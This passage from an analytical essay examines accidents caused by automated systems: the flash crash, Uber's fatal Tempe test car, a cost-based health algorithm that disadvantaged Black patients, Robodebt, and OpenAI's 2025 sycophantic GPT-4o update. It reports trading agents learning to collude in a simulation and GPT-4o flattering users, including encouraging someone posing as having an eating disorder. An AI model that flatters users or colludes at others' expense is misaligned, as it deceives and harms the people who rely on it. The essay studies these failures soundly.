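Perrow's account of tight coupling fits the flash crash best. Trading programs can respond to a new order in millionths of a second, and firms that trade the same or similar securities in several markets spread a price change between them almost at once. Min and Borch argue that automated markets are tightly coupled and complex, and therefore prone to normal accidents. Perrow denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident, because he blamed it on wrongdoing by financiers. The flash crash is a better candidate, since the only proven wrongdoing probably had little effect.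 The theory would still have to be extended to cover it, because most of the parts worked.

High-reliability theory does worse, because a precaution that is prudent for one firm can leave the market without buyers if many firms take it at once. Min and Borch studied Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with many of the habits that Weick and colleagues recommend. In 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables through which the firm monitored its trading in Chicago. The trading itself was unaffected, but staff judged their backup monitoring too slow and withdrew from the market within 30 minutes. In 2010, the late price data set off automatic pauses at many firms at the same moment, and the market lost its buyers.

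Stop-loss orders sell automatically once a price falls below a set level. This protects their owner but pushes the price down towards the level that triggers somebody else's order. A market full of careful firms can therefore be more fragile than any of them realizes. A response that takes thirty minutes is too slow, since the E-mini fell and recovered in 36 minutes.

STAMP explains the seller's program well, since the program had feedback about volume but none about whether real buyers remained. It is less useful for explaining why one firm's mistake spread so far and so quickly.

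### Pauses and price bands

The CME's safeguard paused trading when waiting stop orders were about to push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it did every morning. The pause gave the market the slack it lacked, because buyers had time to return. A market is unusually easy to stop this way because prices stay where they are during a pause.

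Aldrich and colleagues are not sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 were increasingly delayed as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the system began to label these reports as late, and prices started to recover. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation tentative, and the pause may still have been necessary for the recovery.

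CME Group and Chilton called for pauses and price limits in other markets too. US regulators strengthened their *circuit breakers*, which stop trading when prices move too far too fast. From 2013, stock exchanges also used price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price. These measures were in place well before anyone charged Sarao. They slow a fall whatever started it, so they did not depend on whether he, Waddell & Reed or the high-frequency traders were to blame.

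Trading pauses have limits. Those on the New York Stock Exchange did nothing to calm the market on 6 May, and a pause in one market can send orders to another. In October 2014 the price of US government bonds rose sharply for six minutes and fell back over the next six for no apparent reason. Exchanges reward some firms for always offering to buy and sell, but current rules often let those firms leave the market during a crisis. Min and Borch also suggest requiring them to stay, which would keep some buyers present at the firms' expense.

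### When the agents learn

Trading firms have since begun to use programs that learn. Tyler Capital's system has devised its own strategies since 2014, and in 2018 the firm tested what might happen if several of these strategies interacted badly and set off a panic. Staff had to relax some of the system's controls to make the scenario possible. That was reassuring, but the test covered only one firm's programs.

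Trading programs that learn from experience can also do harm together without causing a crash. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several programs learned by trial and error to trade for profit. The programs learned to compete less with one another and earned more than they would have in a competitive market, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. This is specification-level harm, since every program met its training objective at other investors' expense. A circuit breaker would not help, because prices never move suddenly enough to trigger it. Because the result comes from a simulation, it shows that such collusion is possible but not how common it is.

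*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats collusion as one of three ways groups of AI agents can fail, along with conflict and poor coordination. It also warns of feedback loops between agents, like those in the 2010 crash. Such loops may be harder to interrupt outside finance. Every E-mini trade passed through a single exchange, which could see the price and stop all the programs at once. Agents that send emails, buy goods or change software for different companies have no shared exchange, so someone would first have to decide what to measure and who may stop the agents.

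## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. Prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee who sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Nothing in the car broke, and much of what its software did was what Uber's engineers had designed it to do.

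### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and the limit was 45. The road was dry and had street lights, but it had no pedestrian crossing at that point. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

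| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
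| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans to slow down gently |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

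The software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and from the usual goal of that kind of object. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the previous positions and so could not determine which way the object had been moving. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and predicted that they would stay where they were. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never kept a long enough record of her positions to detect this.

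The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had limited how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what it could manage on that road) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 metres per second cubed). If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software did nothing for one second, to allow time for it to check whether the hazard was real or for the operator to take over. It did not warn the operator when this delay began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision after the delay, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It did not brake hard only to reduce the force of the impact.

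The delay was a serious flaw, but removing it alone would probably not have prevented the collision. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, longer than remained. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph. The seconds lost to reclassification mattered more. When Uber simulated the crash with software it had revised by September 2018, the car recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

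### Malfunctions, limits and design choices

The NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and the driving system reported no failures during the trip. The software never recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian. This was the closest it came to a malfunction, but it is better described as a performance limit, because engineers expect a system under development to misclassify some objects. It would be a malfunction if Uber had specified how reliably the software should recognize people and the software had not met that requirement.

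Even the misclassification may have been partly a design choice. In one passage, the NTSB attributes it to the lack of a crosswalk, since the design did not account for jaywalkers. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians anywhere but did not predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk.

Discarding an object's previous positions and leaving jaywalkers out of the software's specification were design choices, although one could call the omission of jaywalkers an unfinished feature. Uber certainly knew that people jaywalk. It trained its operators with motorized dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

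Uber also chose the one-second delay and the rule against braking to soften a crash, to keep false alarms from causing violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be technically reasonable but objects to combining it with the braking rule. Uber later dropped both and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car, but Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research,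 a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system should take priority, so the conflict was real but the companies could have solved it earlier.

Uber's instructions required the operator, Vasquez, to watch the road with her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and banned phones. She did not follow them. If she counts as part of the system, then one part of it departed from the specification, and the harm might not have happened if she had complied. But the specification was also flawed, because it depended on a person staying alert for hours while the car drove itself, which people do badly.

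### One operator and no safety plan

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and no second person was there to notice a hazard or object to phone use.

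Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations handled safety management alongside his or her other duties, without experience in it. The cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use. They dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

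Arizona required very little of companies that tested automated cars with a person inside. They did not have to apply for permission or describe how they would keep operators attentive. California required a permit. Uber had refused to apply for one, arguing that a car with a driver did not need it, and California revoked its cars' registrations. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state, according to Stanton, Salmon and colleagues in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. In its guidance, the federal government asked developers to submit safety reports, but submission was voluntary and nobody assessed the reports.

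Rasmussen's account of drift explains this better than Perrow's theory does. Engineers suppressed automatic braking because they could rely on an operator. Managers removed the second operator because the tablet had simplified the work, and supervisors rarely checked on the one who remained. Each decision weakened one defence and made the others more important. Someone could have foreseen how these failures would combine, which is not true of a normal accident. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". In STAMP's terms, feedback was also missing at two levels, since the car warned Vasquez of the hazard too late and her managers did not look at how she was working.

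Uber's changes addressed most of these problems. When it resumed testing in December 2018, each car again had two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The company also set up a separate safety department. Arizona had not changed any of its testing requirements by November 2019, so another developer could have tested there the same way Uber had.

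### What the investigators called the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Arizona law required her to give way to cars there, and she had taken enough methamphetamine to affect her judgement.

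This ranking does not fit well with how NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the same findings. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported that he called the actions of the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem", the safety culture. In a statement quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, but the official probable cause is the last link in that chain.

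By law, the NTSB does not assign fault, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. But when its finding of probable cause names one person's failure, the finding is easy to read as a verdict. When Vasquez was sentenced five years after the crash, a news report repeated that failure as the main cause.

### Eight methods applied to one crash

Stanton and colleagues used the Tempe crash to choose a method for a proposed British agency that would investigate road accidents. They analysed it in eight ways and scored each method on how many levels of the system it covered, how well it fitted Rasmussen's principles, how sound it was and how practical. They recommended the AcciMap, together with an *Actor Map*, a chart of everyone who shares responsibility for safety. Their Actor Map had 19 actors and their AcciMap 39 decisions, actions and events. This simplified table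 combines their findings with the remedies they proposed:

| Level | Findings | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| International and national bodies | No standards for designing or testing automated cars | Write them |
| Government and regulators | Few rules on testing; Arizona hoped for investment | Require and enforce permits |
| Company and city | Uber had not identified risky behaviour; a brick path on the central strip looked like a crossing | Study the operator's workload; fence off the path |
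| Technical and operational managers | One operator with several tasks on long shifts; Volvo's braking switched off | Two operators with dual controls; leave safety systems on |
| Driving | Operator not watching; pedestrian affected by drugs | One person always watches the road |
| Equipment and surroundings | Software misclassified the pedestrian | Keep phones in the glovebox |

The apparent cause of the crash depended heavily on the method used to analyze it. A method called STEP puts events on a timeline and does not include managers or regulators. Its timeline starts when Vasquez drives out of the garage, and its most striking fact is a police estimate that she looked down 204 times in 11.8 miles, which makes a careless driver look like the obvious cause.

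A *fault tree* works back from an accident to the conditions that together produced it. The tree for this crash has three: Herzberg crossed at an unsafe place, Uber's engineers had turned off the Volvo's automatic braking, and Vasquez, the operator, reacted too late. It gives the engineers as prominent a place as Vasquez. It also lists likely reasons she was using a phone, including eight-hour shifts, repetitive work and being alone.

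HFACS, a method from aviation that sorts failures into fixed categories, focuses on Uber's management. Using it, Stanton and colleagues found that the operator had too many tasks and that the company had not looked for risky behaviour in its test programme. In its usual form, HFACS does not cover government. Only the AcciMap and the STAMP analysis covered every level, and the STAMP analysis also included Volvo, which had allowed Uber to switch off Volvo's braking system.

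The comparison favoured the AcciMap because two of the four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen, who invented it. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge this for one of the two sets. They also relied on their own experience to judge the methods against the practical criteria, and they concede that there is little evidence on whether different analysts would get the same results with most of the methods.

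A bigger problem was that the analysts had only a short preliminary report from NTSB, so they relied partly on news stories. They wrote that the road was unlit and that Uber had turned off Volvo's braking to prevent a jerky ride, but NTSB's final report contradicts both claims. None of the eight analyses mentions that the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions or that it made no provision for jaywalkers, the two facts that best explain why it reacted so late. Some methods consider causes further from the crash than others, but none can make up for technical details that investigators have not yet obtained.

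### The prosecution of Vasquez

The county prosecutors responsible for Tempe had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to a neighbouring county's attorney, Sheila Polk. Polk (2019) returned it with a letter that found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She advised the police to find out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night". Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), so no civil court examined the company's share of the fault either.

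Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, *Arizona State Law Journal*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that it had only been a matter of time before something like this happened (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

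The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. Records show that her account was streaming a television programme, *The Voice*, for the whole trip. Her lawyers said it was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, while she read a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee. Just after the crash, she told investigators she had been using the tablet, but it had recorded no input from her at that time. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested these accounts. If her lawyers were right, Uber's messages may have helped distract her, but she was still not watching the road.

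### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

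Research on monitoring supports her view of Tempe. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. She cited evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. The NTSB reviewed later studies and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation and are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and each uneventful trip gave her another reason to think that watching was unnecessary.

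Vasquez put a phone in the centre console before leaving the garage and streamed a programme on it from the start of the drive, so her attention did not simply fade. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds at a stretch. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She had at least three weeks' training and knew that the rules forbade phones.

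She also had more control than Elish's term suggests, since she could have taken over at once by touching the brake or turning the wheel. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation, but the operator had more time than that.

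Vasquez could have known better and acted differently, so she deserves some of the blame. So do the managers, who had already caught 18 operators on their phones and still let the others work alone and mostly unchecked. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits how the law divided responsibility better than it fits her conduct. Her guilt justified prosecuting her, but the company still deserved just as much scrutiny.

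### How people divide the blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people judge such cases in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could overrule the first, and either could be a person or a machine. In some crashes only one driver made a mistake, for example when the second driver overruled a correct decision. In others both did, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in.

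When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants put less of the blame on the machine. In the Tempe crash, both made mistakes, with the software as the main driver and Vasquez as the secondary driver. Awad and colleagues conclude that the public may react too mildly to faults in automated cars and legislators may need to set safety standards instead of leaving them to juries.

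These experiments used brief, invented stories, and Vasquez did something worse than miss a hazard, so they cannot show that bias explains her prosecution. However, in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers who made similar mistakes. This is compatible with the earlier experiments if people go easier on a machine mainly when there is also a person to blame. If so, a company may receive less blame for faulty software when it keeps a human supervisor in the car, even if the supervisor makes the car little safer.

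## The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals use algorithms to decide which patients should get extra care. In 2019 researchers showed that one of the most widely used algorithms favoured white patients over sicker Black patients. The algorithm had no bug, and its predictions of cost were accurate for both groups. Unlike the Tempe crash, the harm had no single date or place. The researchers found it only by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records.

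### How the algorithm chose patients

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals try to pick the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, algorithms of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

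The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs, but not race. It used these to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year, and that prediction became the patient's risk score. Cost was a *proxy target*, something developers train a model to predict because the thing they care about is harder to measure. It stood in for health, which has no single measure, because insurers record every bill.

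### What the study found

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 percent for enrollment and asked doctors to consider enrolling the rest of the top 45 percent. Outside researchers can seldom see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, training objective and scores, as well as records of what later happened to the patients.

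| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions at the score for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Next year's cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Next year's cost in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same health-care costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

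This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The gap averaged $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 among those with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting time off work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

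The bias appears only when one compares equally ill patients. A comparison of averages would not have revealed it, because Black patients were sicker overall, so on average their care cost more and their scores were slightly higher than those of white patients.

To estimate the size of the disparity, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the group selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A hospital could not copy this procedure, because it relied on knowing how ill patients turned out to be. The researchers also trained new models, which are a better guide to what a different target could achieve in practice. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top group when the model predicted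 total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. By the study's statistical test, that difference could easily be due to chance.

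### Two patients with the same illnesses

Suppose Ann and Beth both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. Ann sees her specialists regularly, and her care next year will cost $12,000. Beth cannot easily leave work for appointments, so her care will cost $10,800. The study found a difference of about this size between patients with the same illnesses. The hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is above $11,000.

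A perfect model predicts both costs to the dollar, so Ann gets the help and Beth does not. Beth will qualify if a fifth illness adds $1,500 to her bills, but by then she will be sicker than Ann was when Ann qualified.

More accurate cost predictions would not help Beth. A cruder model that did not distinguish between the two women might predict $11,400 for both, which would get them both admitted. A model that predicted the number of illnesses would also make the same prediction for both. The training objective was flawed by the test for specification-level harm, because a system that met that objective perfectly would still have caused the harm.

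### Changing what the algorithm predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on data from about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same data and training method but had the algorithm predict an index that combined health and cost instead of future cost alone. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. The researchers continued to work with the company without pay to include the improvements in a later version.

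Changing the target from cost to health made the model worse at identifying high-cost patients. The patients ranked highest by the researchers' cost model accounted for 16.5 percent of all spending, compared with 12.1 percent for their health model. But total cost was a questionable target even for a hospital that cared only about money. Care management increases spending on things like primary care and saves money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays. A model trained to predict those avoidable costs captured more of them than the total-cost model did (21.5 percent against 18.7), and 21 percent of the patients in its top group were Black.

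*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, tested a method called AEquity for finding such problems earlier. It reports that, in this case, data from only 1,024 patients were enough to identify which of three targets (total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions) produced the least bias. A developer could run such a check cheaply, but someone would first have to think of the alternatives to cost.

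Other algorithms can have the same problem. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) warns that spending and the number of medical visits reflect what people can afford and what their insurance covers, so models that use them as measures of health may underestimate the needs of poorer patients.

### What regulators did

UnitedHealth Group sold the algorithm as Impact Pro. Within days of the study's publication, New York's financial and health regulators told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. The regulators called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The company replied that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's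 *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

That reply is accurate about the training objective, but the algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and it did that badly for Black patients. As with Mars Polar Lander, whether the software worked as specified depends on which statement of its purpose one uses.

A 2024 federal rule bars hospitals and insurers from discriminating through the tools they use to make decisions about patients' care. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. These two duties took effect in May 2025, according to *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department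 of Health and Human Services.

The duties cover an older equation for kidney function that adjusted its result for race, so Black patients needed more advanced kidney failure to get the same care. They would also cover the cost algorithm, which left out race but used age and sex. The government's explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (2024) cites Obermeyer and colleagues but does not require hospitals to look for every tool that measures race indirectly, because there are so many possible indirect measures. It tells hospitals to question a developer if they have reason to think a tool could discriminate, and the general ban still applies. Even so, a hospital that saw age and sex among the inputs might check for bias only by age and sex and never compare Black and white patients.

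In July 2026 HHS ended *disparate-impact* liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Under the old regulations, a hospital could break the law by using a neutral-looking method that had a discriminatory effect. HHS will now act only against intentional discrimination, though it will still treat statistical disparities as evidence of intent. It argues that the statute never covered unintended effects and that the old rules encouraged hospitals to sort people by race. The health-law professor Sara Rosenbaum had already objected to a similar change by the Justice Department. In *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* (2026), she points out that the statute simply bans "discrimination", and that regulators had read it to include effects since the 1960s.

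The effect on the 2024 rule is uncertain. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) describes the change as limited to Title VI. But the text of the 2024 rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires hospitals to follow the Title VI regulations, which no longer mention discriminatory effects. Nobody has suggested that UnitedHealth meant to disadvantage Black patients, so a regulator who had to prove intent would probably have no case.

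### Why nothing raised an alarm

Perrow's theory explains little about this case. The hospital and its doctors had plenty of time to question a score before it did harm, so the system was loosely coupled. The harm also didn't depend on several small failures interacting, since choosing cost as the target was enough to cause it. The case looks more like one of Downer's epistemic accidents, because a false belief about cost and need affected everyone the algorithm scored. But researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so the belief was hard to justify.

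The habits of high-reliability organizations would have helped only a little. Staff who look for small errors would have found few, because patients' actual costs were close to the predictions. A doctor might have wondered why a very ill patient had a low score, but one doctor sees too few patients to notice a pattern across thousands.

An account based on missing feedback, as in STAMP, explains the case better. The manufacturer could compare its predictions with the bills, but apparently nobody regularly compared the scores with how ill patients of each race were. In 2016, an outside evaluation by the Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed even a conventional test of whether it was a valid measure, because it is reliable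 and easy to measure.

More feedback of the same kind would only have made everyone more confident. Kroll and colleagues write that the developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of target was hiding it. Nobody would think to measure the difference between cost and need without first suspecting that the two could diverge. A review of the objective before the system is used is one occasion to ask whether they do.

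### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the term *problem of many hands* in 1980 for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. The cost algorithm is a good example because each party's actions seemed reasonable. Insurers' contracts rewarded hospitals for controlling costs. The manufacturer chose to predict cost, as the whole industry did, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The hospital bought a leading product, and its doctors consulted the scores.

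*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) attributes the failure to three groups. Data scientists may not have realized how much unequal access to care would affect a model based on cost, compliance staff may not have known how to audit it, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment. This is plausible, but it makes the groups' shares of the failure look more equal than they were.

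The manufacturer was in the best position to find the problem and avoid it. It chose cost as the target, and it was able to confirm the problem with its own data once outsiders had explained it. The hospital also had the necessary medical records, but it had less reason to doubt a standard product. Individual doctors had neither the data nor any control over the target. The harm could have happened without misconduct by any one person at the manufacturer, so the company itself should bear the responsibility. Disparate-impact law is well suited to such cases because it does not require intent to discriminate.

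### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also harmed people through software that worked as intended, but it was much easier to identify who was at fault. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and demanded repayment if the result did not match what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported no income. The computers did the calculation correctly, but the law did not allow the government to establish debts this way. The scheme wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

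A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, reported in 2023 that officials and ministers had adopted and defended Robodebt despite warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the scheme's income averaging would require a change in the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not include that advice. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister at the time and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard appeals ruled several times that such debts had no legal basis, but the department neither appealed the rulings nor stopped the scheme. Unlike the makers of the cost algorithm, who lacked feedback about illness, the officials behind Robodebt disregarded the feedback they received.

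The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it later refunded the money it had collected. The royal commission referred several people for possible legal action in a sealed chapter of its report. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025. The government had already paid A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

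## The flattering version of GPT-4o that passed its tests in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users. As with the health-care algorithm, the developers had trained a model towards something easy to record, in this case users' approval. But OpenAI had published a rule against flattery, and some of its testers had sensed a problem before the release.

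### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI explained the episode in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to sample prompts, each reply gets scores from several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

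The April update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, newer data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The company then ran four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Why it did not stop the update |
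|---|---|---|
| Prepared tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | None specifically measured flattery |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Flattery can harm users who mean no harm |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in use | Some testers felt something was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial |

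OpenAI released the update to all users on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Besides praising people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, which ChatGPT gave. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

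### How a reward for approval produces flattery

Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. An honest reply points out the flaw, and a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. The main reward signal gives the honest reply 8 points and the flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. Training favours the reply with the higher weighted average, so the result depends on how much weight the ratings carry:

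| Weight of users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If the ratings start with a weight of 20 percent and two separate changes each add 10 points, the honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both. The numbers are invented, but in the same way a developer can test each change separately, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a model that flatters users. Over many prompts, the model learns a general habit of agreeing because agreement keeps scoring higher.

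People also rate a reply on the spot, before they know whether the advice was any good. Someone who gives business advice a thumbs-up cannot take it back when the business fails a year later. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The user trial had the same weakness. It counted thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn, so a good result was weak evidence that the replies were good for people.

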